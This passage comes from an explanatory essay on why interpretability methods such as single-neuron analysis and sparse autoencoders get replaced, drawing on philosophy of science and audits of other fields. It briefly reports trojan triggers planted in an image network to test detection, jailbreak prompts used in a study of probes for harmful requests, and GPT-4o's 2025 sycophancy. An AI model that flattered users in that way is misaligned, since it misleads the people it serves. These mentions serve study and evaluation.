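where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and the *fᵢ* are the strengths of the dictionary directions it used. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises using many directions, and *λ* sets the balance between them. A lower loss shows that the new SAE rewrites activations more accurately, or with less total use of its dictionary, or both. It does not show that the directions match anything the network uses in its own computation, or that they would help anyone detect a fault. If researchers select SAEs by this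 loss, they will get SAEs with a lower loss, but *r* could be high or low.

Casper also complained that researchers tended to design their own evaluations, which let them choose measures that favoured their method. To check this, he looked at every paper accepted by the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 with "interpretability" in its title. He judged that none of the four connected its method to anything of practical value. One trained image classifiers to produce cleaner saliency maps and compared the maps with a random baseline, but not with comparable earlier methods. Four papers are too few to represent the field, and one of them was a theoretical paper that did not study neural networks. All four also predate most work on SAEs. However, Barez and colleagues were still making a similar complaint about plausible-looking output in their 2026 survey.

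Casper proposed judging methods by whether they help people predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, control it through deliberate edits, or replace it with something simpler. To test prediction, he and several colleagues hid 12 "trojans" in an image network, each of which made the network misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. They used nine methods to generate images that might reveal the triggers, and asked people to identify each trigger from a list of options. Three of the four feature visualisation methods did poorly, and even with the better methods, people chose the right trigger less than half the time on average. Combining all nine methods gave the best results overall.

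A test like this helps researchers choose between methods because they planted the triggers and know the right answers. But a method that finds planted faults may not find those that arise naturally. Researchers have also tried to score methods better by using proxy tasks, and a team at Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority partly because of how SAEs performed on practical tasks.

Not everyone agrees that usefulness is the right goal, and Olah and colleagues put truth first. The two goals can conflict. A steering vector may reliably control a model's behaviour even though nobody understands why it works, while a correct account of a small circuit may have no immediate use. The same score could then correlate strongly with one goal and weakly with the other, so researchers with different goals could reasonably disagree about whether a replacement was an improvement.

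### Rewards for novelty

Even a field with good tests can select poor methods if careers depend on something else. Smaldino and McElreath modeled this process with 100 simulated laboratories that test hypotheses, only one in ten of which is true. The laboratories never cheat, but they differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives. They can always publish a positive result on a new hypothesis but never a negative one.

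Effort has two effects in the model. It slows a laboratory down, so that the chance of starting a new study in any round is

*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

where *e* is effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. It also reduces the false-positive rate, *α*:

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

where *W* is the probability of detecting a true effect. The laboratories start with *W* = 0.8 and *e* = 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. In each round, one of the older laboratories closes and a successful one founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Success depends on publications.

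These formulas put strong pressure on laboratories to be careless. A careful laboratory with an effort of 75 starts a study in about 63% of rounds, and 12.5% of its studies of new hypotheses give a positive result. About 36% of those positive results are false. A laboratory with the minimum effort of 1 starts a study in every round, and 68% of its studies give a positive result, but about 88% of these are false. The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many papers. Smaldino and McElreath ran the model for a million rounds and found that careless methods took over, even though no individual had decided to lower their standards.

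They then added replication, under conditions that should have favoured careful work. Laboratories could publish every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing it. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories escaped detection long enough to outcompete the others, and their methods spread.

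Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, checked these results with a new version of the program. Kohrt's team wrote it from the published description before looking at the original code, and Smaldino and McElreath joined later to discuss the findings. The new version revealed a coding error, but correcting it did not change the main conclusion. In the corrected model, when laboratories could change how often they replicated, almost all switched to replication for a time, because careless replications were easy to publish. As effort fell further, careless new studies became more rewarding and the laboratories switched back.

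Some evidence suggests that real sciences behave like this. Psychologists have known since at least 1962 that many of their studies are too small to detect the effects they look for. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of this problem in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period. The pattern fits their explanation but does not prove it, because researchers might also have misunderstood the statistics or lacked the money for larger studies.

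Smaldino and McElreath's model is about true and false hypotheses, so it applies to interpretability methods only by analogy. A comparable pressure would exist if researchers got more credit for introducing a method than for tuning an old one or showing that a new one brings no benefit. This would damage selection, because methods would be chosen partly for being new, and retention, because building on someone else's method would earn less credit than starting a new one. The model gives a reason to expect these effects where such rewards exist, but it cannot show how strong they are in interpretability.

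Later work suggests that the decline is not inevitable. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) models laboratories that can put effort into theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Despite the effort required and the pressure to publish, this could lead to better science. Surprisingly, having to choose between a better and a worse set of hypotheses was more beneficial than having access to the better set without any effort. This matters for the debate about foundations because it shows that theory can improve the hypotheses that enter the competition as well as how researchers judge them.

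Journals can also change what they reward. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* discusses registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Registered reports contain negative results much more often than the general literature. An interpretability conference could do the same for comparisons between methods, so that researchers could publish even when a new method did not beat the older ones.

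### What audits of other fields found

Researchers in several fast-moving fields of computer science have reviewed years of published improvements to check whether the gains accumulated. These audits show how a steady supply of apparently better methods can hide a lack of progress, though they can't show what has happened in interpretability.

The first concerned document retrieval, the technology behind search engines. Researchers in this field had standard test collections of documents, queries and judgements about which documents were relevant. Many came from TREC, a long-running programme in which teams compete on the same tasks. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a 2009 workshop paper, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues examined 11 years of papers from one leading conference and five years from another. They found 108 relevant papers and recorded the scores each reported before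 and after adding its new technique.

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) found no upward trend in scores between 1998 and 2008 on the standard task of ranking documents for a query, although most of the papers it examined reported an improvement. New systems rarely beat the best system from the original TREC competition, even though their developers had years of hindsight. A large part of the reason was that the baselines were often worse than the median system in that competition. A researcher could improve a weak system and publish a significant gain without matching what others had achieved a decade earlier.

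Results were also harder to compare than the standard collections suggested, because researchers had combined or cut down 11 base collections to make 83 different versions. Few used a standard retrieval system as a baseline, even though Terrier, a free system released in 2005, could beat all but four of the results published since then on one major collection. In the terms of the worked example, researchers had plenty of variation and a respectable score but lacked retention, because each paper started from its own baseline rather than from the best existing system.

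Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues later concluded in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016) that the evidence for stagnation was weaker than many people thought. The earlier audit had plotted results for short and long versions of the queries together, although the longer ones give a system more information. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only results for short queries, at least two papers had beaten the original best score on each collection, and most papers had beaten it on two collections. Armstrong and colleagues had themselves found steady progress on one web search task.

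Kharazmi and colleagues confirmed that weak baselines can mislead. They applied several techniques for making search results more varied to 71 existing systems of different quality. A significant improvement to a weak system did not reliably predict an improvement to a strong one, even when a technique was tested on several weak systems, and some techniques made strong systems worse. A new interpretability method that beats a poorly tuned probe or an early SAE may likewise have no advantage over the best current version of either.

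Recommender systems, which suggest products or films, are a more recent case. By the late 2010s, neural networks had largely taken over the field's research. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) looked for papers from four major conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed a neural method for producing ranked recommendations. They found 18, but could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They then compared these seven with carefully tuned versions of simple older methods, such as recommending items that similar users had liked.

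The simple methods often outperformed six of the seven neural ones. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In one comparison on a dataset of product reviews, recommending the most popular items to everybody worked best. This put an item the user had chosen among the top five suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. The original paper did not include this baseline.

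An extended study by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, covered 26 papers. The team could reproduce 12 of them, and older non-neural methods could outperform the methods in 11 of those 12. The remaining method was clearly better on only one dataset. The study does not show how the methods in the other 14 papers would have compared. It also covered only one type of recommendation task, and neural methods may have done better elsewhere.

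The studies of recommender systems also explain how poor selection in one round can spread to the next. If researchers compare a neural method only with weak baselines, it may appear to be the new state of the art. Later researchers then use it as their baseline, often without going back to the older methods, so the field retains the wrong method. Two simple methods that performed well in the audit were rarely cited and almost unknown. Interpretability is partly protected against this because probes are still widely used and can be compared with newer tools.

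The third audit covered network pruning, which makes a neural network smaller by removing some of its weights. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues combined results from 81 papers and pruned hundreds of networks under controlled conditions. Their clearest finding was that the field had no standard benchmarks or measures, which made it hard to compare methods or tell how much progress researchers had made in three decades. To help, they released a shared testing framework called ShrinkBench. In 2023, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* still described the field as unclear, and reported that several papers had distorted the comparisons further by using badly chosen training settings.

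Interpretability probably resembles pruning more than document retrieval. Retrieval researchers had common tests but used them inconsistently, so an audit could at least measure the lack of progress, and others could dispute that finding. Pruning researchers had a goal that was easy to state, a smaller network that works as well as the original, but still could not tell how much progress they had made. Interpretability researchers have a goal that is harder to measure, and many of them have evaluated their methods in their own way. Their published results might not be comparable enough for an audit to show whether newer methods are better than older ones.

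## How to tell a productive replacement from a change of fashion

Researchers who cannot compare methods by their published scores can still examine how one method replaced another. The philosopher Imre Lakatos and the psychologist Paul Meehl both proposed tests that need no shared benchmark. They wrote these tests for theories, so applying them to an interpretability method means testing the assumptions behind it, such as that each neuron represents one thing.

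### New predictions or patches

Karl Popper wanted scientists to reject a theory when its predictions failed. Imre Lakatos thought this was too strict. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's mechanics, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos judged whole *research programmes*, each a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. Auxiliary hypotheses connect the core to observations. An astronomer cannot predict where a planet will appear tonight from Newton's laws alone, because that also depends on the positions and masses of other bodies. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change an auxiliary hypothesis, perhaps by proposing an unseen planet.

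Researchers could protect any theory forever in this way, so Lakatos set two conditions. A programme is *progressive* if each new version predicts surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. A fact counts as surprising only if neither a rival programme nor common knowledge already predicts it. Edmond Halley met this standard when he used Newton's mechanics to calculate when and where a comet would return, and it appeared as predicted 72 years later. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and explained only afterwards why it happened in Russia.

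When one interpretability method replaces another, we can therefore ask whether the new method led researchers to expect something new that they then confirmed. The answer may change with time. Copernicus's astronomy implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly as the Earth moves around the Sun, but nobody detected this until 1838, almost three centuries after he published. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so any verdict on a method only a few years old has to be provisional.

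### Refuted or forgotten

In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) wrote that researchers in well-developed sciences usually either accept a theory as part of established knowledge or give it up when facts contradict it. He complained that neither happened in "soft" fields such as social and personality psychology, where psychologists took up a new theory enthusiastically, applied it widely, got inconsistent results, made excuses for them and eventually lost interest.

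One of Meehl's examples was "level of aspiration", meaning what people demand of themselves. When he was a student in the late 1930s and early 1940s, psychology journals were full of articles about it. By the 1970s, the textbooks he checked either left it out or gave it a couple of sentences. Meehl thought the idea probably had some merit, but psychologists had neither built it into a larger theory nor shown it was empty. Another example was the "risky shift", the claim that groups take greater risks than individuals. A reviewer who went through 196 papers from the 1960s concluded that the original problem was still unsolved.

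Meehl's complaint suggests also asking whether anyone can say what was wrong with a retired method and which of its results still hold. If researchers moved on without answering this, their successors cannot tell which old findings are safe to use.

Negative results often fail to settle the matter, for a reason that Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, set out formally. A prediction never follows from a theory *T* alone. It also requires auxiliary theories *A*₁ and *A*₂, the assumption *C*ₚ that nothing else interferes, and the assumption *C*ₙ that the experimenters did what they intended:

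*T* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and *C*ₚ and *C*ₙ → prediction

If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of its supporting assumptions is false, but the researcher can't tell which from the failure alone. If the four supporting assumptions each have an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 41% (0.8⁴), so even a correct theory will often appear to fail. Tan's worry about missing feature directions is an example, since a failed search may be due to the data rather than the hypothesis.

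Researchers therefore have to decide when a failing theory deserves a repair. Building on Lakatos, Meehl argues that a theory deserves one if it has made precise and unexpected predictions (*Appraising and Amending Theories*, 2025, a summary of another of his papers). He also argues that the repair should follow from the theory's core without altering it, and should lead to new predictions that pass new tests.

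### From single neurons to learned directions

The move from single neurons to dictionaries of directions is a good case for these tests because its history is well documented. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey dates the first report of polysemantic neurons in deep artificial networks to 2016. The idea of superposition appeared in writing the same year. In 2018 Olah stressed that these neurons were a serious problem for interpretability, and he and his colleagues suggested superposition as the cause. Researchers then made little visible progress on the problem until 2022.

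In Lakatos's terms, the hard core was the claim that networks consist of features connected into circuits. The idea that features correspond to individual neurons was an auxiliary hypothesis, and researchers dropped it to save the core. Its replacement, superposition, could have been a mere excuse, since researchers can blame it for any neuron they can't interpret. Whether it was more than an excuse depends on what else the superposition hypothesis predicted.

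Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in tiny networks whose features they had invented, so they knew the right answer. Each input *x* was a list of *n* features. A feature was zero with probability *S*, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into a smaller number of values, *h*, and then reconstruct it:

*h* = *Wx*

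*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduced the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, and errors counted more for features that Elhage and colleagues had marked as important.

The smallest example has two features and a single value in which to store them. The network can use the value for the first feature and ignore the second, or it can store both in opposite directions, as *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and read them back as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0, then *h* is 0.8 and the network correctly recovers 0.8 and 0. If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0.6, then *h* is 0.2 and the network recovers 0.2 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.6. Sharing therefore causes errors only when both features are active.

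Let *p* be the chance that a feature is active, and let both features be equally important. The average squared error is then:

- *p*²/3 if the two features share the value
- *p*/3 − *p*²/4 if the network stores only the first feature and always guesses the average for the second

Sharing is the better of these two strategies when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. When each feature is active 1% of the time, sharing reduces the error about a hundredfold. The best strategy changes abruptly at 4/7, and Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp changes in the networks they trained. Without the ReLU, superposition never reduced the error.

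Larger toy networks behaved in more elaborate ways. With five features and two values, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were common. When they were rare, it could arrange all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself, using

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *W*ᵢ is the direction that stores feature *i* and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at values such as 1/2, where two features point in opposite directions, and 2/3, where three form a triangle. Toy networks could also calculate in superposition. A network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features, although a network that kept features separate would have needed two neurons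 for each.

These experiments showed that superposition can occur in a neural network. Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" how far the results would generalise to real networks.

### What held up in real models

Elhage and colleagues mostly checked the toy models against facts about real networks that researchers already knew. Real networks have polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to only one feature, and the image classifier InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. The theory suggests an explanation for this last pattern, which is that later layers detect complex things such as floppy ears, and these are rarer than simple edges. But Lakatos would have given the theory little credit for explaining familiar observations.

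Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence for superposition, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* helps show why by distinguishing the two. Superposition guarantees that some neurons are polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two neurons output *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, both respond to both features, but nothing is in superposition because there are only two features for the two neurons to represent.

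The theory was more useful for guiding new work. If features are overlapping directions, researchers should be able to find them with sparse coding, the older technique that SAEs adapt. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that the toy models prompted efforts to do this. The resulting dictionaries contained many directions with much clearer meanings than single neurons, and Barez and colleagues report that some of those directions causally affect a model's behaviour. This is the best argument for calling the replacement progressive, because a researcher who expected to find meaning in individual neurons would have had no reason to look for these directions. However, other explanations remain possible, including Tan's suggestion that SAEs may be sorting activations into clusters.

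Researchers disagree about whether the dictionaries confirm the superposition hypothesis. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats them as direct evidence, arguing that because the study of Claude 3 Sonnet recovered millions of features from a space with far fewer dimensions, the features must be nearly perpendicular to one another. But researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so a large count partly reflects their choice. A crowded space could also contain bundles of near-duplicate directions instead of nearly perpendicular ones, and larger dictionaries are known to split one feature into several. It is safer to call superposition a hypothesis rather than an established fact in large language models, as Barez and colleagues still do later in 2026.

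The toy models' account of geometry has needed more revision. In those models, overlap between features mainly added noise, which the network had to limit. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that this does not explain the clusters and circles of related features found in real language models. When features tend to occur together, their overlap can strengthen the signal. For example, if texts about skiing usually mention snow, some overlap between the skiing and snow features helps the model more than it hurts. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of this, since related features that could not be perpendicular tended to lie side by side. They had also warned that the neat shapes they found might be partly specific to the toy models.

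By Lakatos's standard, this repair is promising but incomplete, because it reproduces patterns that researchers had already seen. A stronger test would be to predict how features are laid out in an unexamined model from how they occur together in text. The toy models also suggested a riskier prediction about *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes designed to fool a network. As superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these inputs. If the same link exists in real networks, the more robust ones should contain less superposition. Nobody would have expected this from polysemantic neurons alone, although Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explained.

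Single-neuron analysis does fairly well on Meehl's question because researchers can explain why it fails, rather than having just lost interest in it. The theory also suggests where it should still work. In the toy networks, neurons were more likely to be clean when the features they represented were common or important. Olah's curve detectors can therefore remain a sound result even though neurons are no longer the default unit of analysis. It is less clear whether the same will be true of SAEs, for which Sharkey lists a growing number of unsolved problems and partial fixes that do not fit together.

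### The track-record argument

A replacement can pass these tests even if the field never produces anything useful. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think this is roughly what has happened. Their article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describes five cases in which promising work disappointed.

| Method or study | Early promise | What went wrong |
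|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation, 2015 | Neurons in image classifiers seemed to detect things such as whiskers | Many neurons responded to several unrelated things, and typical visualisations were hard to interpret |
| Saliency maps | The highlighted parts of an image looked important to people | A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network |
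| Single neurons in the language model BERT, 2021 | The sentences that most excited a neuron shared a clear pattern | The pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset |
| Circuit analysis of the language model Chinchilla, 2023 | Researchers found components involved in a task in a model with 70 billion weights | The work took months, and the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly |
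| Sparse autoencoders | They seemed to break activations into a few meaningful parts | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests |

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue on theoretical grounds that reducing terabytes of model weights to the paragraph-long explanation people want is likely to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They describe the returns from mechanistic interpretability so far as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend planning as if it will not work out, though they do not want all the research to stop. They prefer *representation engineering*, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, and which they say has already made models more honest and more resistant to attack. The article presents this as their own work, so they are not neutral judges of the alternatives.

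Their argument resembles the *pessimistic induction*, which philosophers usually credit to Larry Laudan. In 1981 Laudan listed theories that had seemed successful but that scientists now reject, including the theory that heat is a fluid and an early theory of static electricity. He argued that if success did not show that those theories were true, it is weak evidence for current theories too. Hendrycks and Hiscott apply similar reasoning to the usefulness of methods rather than the truth of theories.

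Laudan's theories had often made correct predictions, while many of the methods in the table had produced little more than an impressive demonstration. The table is therefore fairly good evidence that an exciting early result does little to predict whether a method will last, but weaker evidence that the whole approach will fail. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). Five failures in five attempts would give the next method a one in seven chance. If the list had left out two successes, the estimate would rise to one in three. The rule assumes that the cases are a fair sample, but Hendrycks and Hiscott selected theirs to illustrate disappointment.

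The result also depends on which methods we count. Saliency maps arguably don't count, since Olah meant the label "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude them. If we count every attempt to understand networks from the inside, we should also include representation engineering and treat its early successes with the same suspicion.

Several of these methods were dropped because they failed tests, unlike the theories Meehl complained about, which faded as researchers lost interest. To test saliency maps, researchers scrambled a network's weights, saw that some maps hardly changed, and concluded that those maps could not be showing what the network had learned. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of method turnover, that the field has no tests that can expose a bad method. But eliminating bad methods does not by itself give the field anything to build on.

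### Potts's replies

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper for a meeting of interpretability researchers, Potts (2025) responds to similar doubts by arguing that interpretability has already improved AI models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisations of an image network to find a better one. The discovery of induction heads led to improvements in state space models, a type of language model that competes with transformers. Other researchers improved image models after studying register tokens, which are extra inputs that carry no part of the picture.

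These examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that returns are "roughly nonexistent". But Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn, which makes his case easier to argue. For example, he includes the study of how transformers keep track of word order, which helped developers build models that can handle very long texts. If every careful look at a network counts as interpretability, then interpretability is almost certain to be useful.

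His examples are also mostly about making models work better, while Hendrycks and Hiscott are concerned with safety. On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour. Developers found the causes through informal analysis, then changed the model's post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a circuit or an activation to detect or fix the problem, and Potts wrote that he still had no success story.

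Potts also replies that entire areas of AI have come back from disfavour. Researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until about 2022. These recoveries show that a poor record is not conclusive, as Lakatos also thought. But Potts lists only areas that recovered, so his sample is as selective as the one Hendrycks and Hiscott use, and it cannot show how often a neglected area deserves a second chance. Potts recommends assessing claims one at a time instead of dismissing whole areas, which is more defensible than expecting a neglected area to recover.

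### When the models change

AI developers keep changing the models, which neither view of method turnover takes into account. Biologists have studied the same species of fruit fly for a century, but the models that interpretability researchers study can be out of date within a few years. A method may then fall out of use even though it did what its inventors wanted.

The oldest example is the extraction of finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s. These networks read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary in a single internal state. Researchers grouped similar states and could sometimes describe the network as a simple machine that moves between the groups. Transformers, introduced in 2017, look back at all the earlier tokens instead of keeping a single running state, so the method no longer had an obvious set of states to group.

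Feature visualisation had a similar problem when researchers moved from images to text. It works by adjusting an image's pixels little by little until a neuron responds strongly. A language model's input is a series of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted this gradually because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog".

The shift from images to text also hastened the decline of single-neuron analysis. Many neurons in InceptionV1's early layers correspond clearly to one feature, but Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022 that such neurons seemed rare in large language models. Their theory suggests this is because superposition is most useful for rare features, and language models encode facts about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens. Researchers stopped studying single neurons partly because they had started studying a different kind of network, so the decline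 alone doesn't show that the earlier work was mistaken.

A model's size, like its design, can make a method harder to use. Researchers developed much of circuit analysis on small models, and a 2023 study found it much harder to apply to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, may limit the use of attribution graphs. These models can write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so an explanation of one token may cover only a tiny part of what led to the answer.

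The explanation that "the models changed" can also become an excuse of the kind Lakatos warned about. Researchers can check it by applying the retired method to the models it was built for. Single-neuron analysis has mixed results on this test. It still works for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but the same network contains polysemantic neurons, a problem researchers had noticed in image networks before they turned to language models. The newer models made the method's existing failures much harder to ignore.

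Further changes in model design could revive old methods. Many large language models now use a *mixture of experts*, a design that runs only some groups of neurons on each input. Such models can have more neurons without proportionally more computation, which reduces the pressure for each neuron to do several jobs. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected them to have less superposition. If they are right, studying single neurons could become more useful again.

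## How sparse autoencoders rose and lost priority

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was the leading method in mechanistic interpretability in 2024. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had put much of its effort into SAEs announced that it was giving them lower priority. The team explained its reasons at length, and other groups published similar tests at about the same time, so this shift away from a leading method is unusually well documented.

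### What an SAE optimises

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts an activation *h* into a list of strengths, one for each direction in the SAE's dictionary, and most of these strengths are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

*fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*)

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₘdₘ* + *c*

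Here *dᵢ* is a direction in the dictionary, *fᵢ* is its strength, and *eᵢ* is the pattern in the activation that switches it on. The *bᵢ* and *c* are adjustable offsets, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and *m* is the number of directions, often at least 32 times the number of entries in *h*. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss given earlier, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*|, averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty.

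Training an SAE requires both the error term and the penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy activations perfectly using almost any large set of directions, so training would not favour meaningful ones. With only the penalty, it would set every strength to zero. Researchers hoped that using both would identify the network's real features. If each activation is a sum of a few features, as the superposition hypothesis implies, then an accurate description that uses only a few directions should use those features.

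The penalty has the side effect of making SAEs underestimate feature strength. Suppose an activation contains one feature of strength *a*, and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction, with length 1. The loss is then (*a* − *f*)² + *λf*, where *f* is the SAE's estimate of the strength and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. This loss is smallest when *f* = *a* − *λ*/2, so if *a* is 1 and *λ* is 0.2, the SAE's estimate is 0.9. Several redesigns set out to fix this. JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active directions instead of their total strength, while TopK SAEs keep only the *k* strongest.

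### Why researchers scored the trade-off

The wave of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) began in autumn 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. Both applied SAEs to small transformers and found directions for things such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Within a year, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

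Nobody had a list of the features that these models use, so researchers could not check whether an SAE had found them. They could, however, automatically measure the reconstruction error and the average number of active directions, known as L0, on any model. They often reported the error as *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation. Allowing more active directions reduces the error, so a low error alone proves little. Researchers therefore trained each design at several levels of sparsity, plotted error against L0, and counted a new design as progress if it had a lower error than the old one at the same L0.

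Designers now had a score to compete on. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) list eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. They also tested the designs on a practical task, training probes on 16 SAE features at a time. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the field had plenty of variation and a precise score, but little evidence that the score correlated much with usefulness.

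Few other practical tests of SAEs existed. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could name only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a real task of controlling or explaining a model, and two in which they had not.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind chose a task that mattered outside interpretability, detecting harmful user requests. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activation, including patterns that separate the training examples only by accident. A probe limited to a few interpretable SAE features should have less opportunity to use such accidental patterns.

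They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. Some harmful prompts included a *jailbreak*, text designed to trick the model into complying, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Other prompts looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters. All the activations came from one layer of a Gemma 2 model with nine billion weights.

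Smith and colleagues measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single SAE features could not fit the training data. Probes that used around 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

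To find out why, the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. AUROC dropped by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that the probes needed to generalise.

The comparison was harder on SAEs than it might appear. While preparing the data, the team noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes very well, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed this and other formatting differences before training the probes, so the linear probe benefited from data that an SAE had helped clean. The baseline also scored 0.999, which left other methods almost no room to score higher. Still, the team had been willing to count a close result in the SAEs' favour, and the SAEs did not achieve one.

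### Probing on 113 datasets

One task could have been a bad fit for SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 tasks, including whether a headline had appeared on a front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They took as much care with five ordinary methods, from linear probes to small neural networks, as with the SAE probes. They then imagined a practitioner who tries every method on held-out data, picks the best one, and measures it on new data. SAEs would be worth having if adding them to the practitioner's options improved the result on new data.

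With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured interpretable features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or randomly mislabelled up to half of the examples. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions, and SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test prompts were of a different kind from the training prompts.

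An SAE feature can be misleading. One that appeared to represent living rooms identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The feature's label was reasonable for the examples people had looked at, but it was too broad.

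Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers, which Kantamneni and colleagues could partly reproduce. In a follow-up comparison, SAE probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. SAE probes that used each feature's strongest response anywhere in the prompt beat them on 19.6%, but these probes had access to more of the text than the baselines did. When the baselines could also combine information from the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, Kantamneni and Engels say that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked for a strong baseline, and that they had wanted SAEs to win.

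### Steering on AxBench

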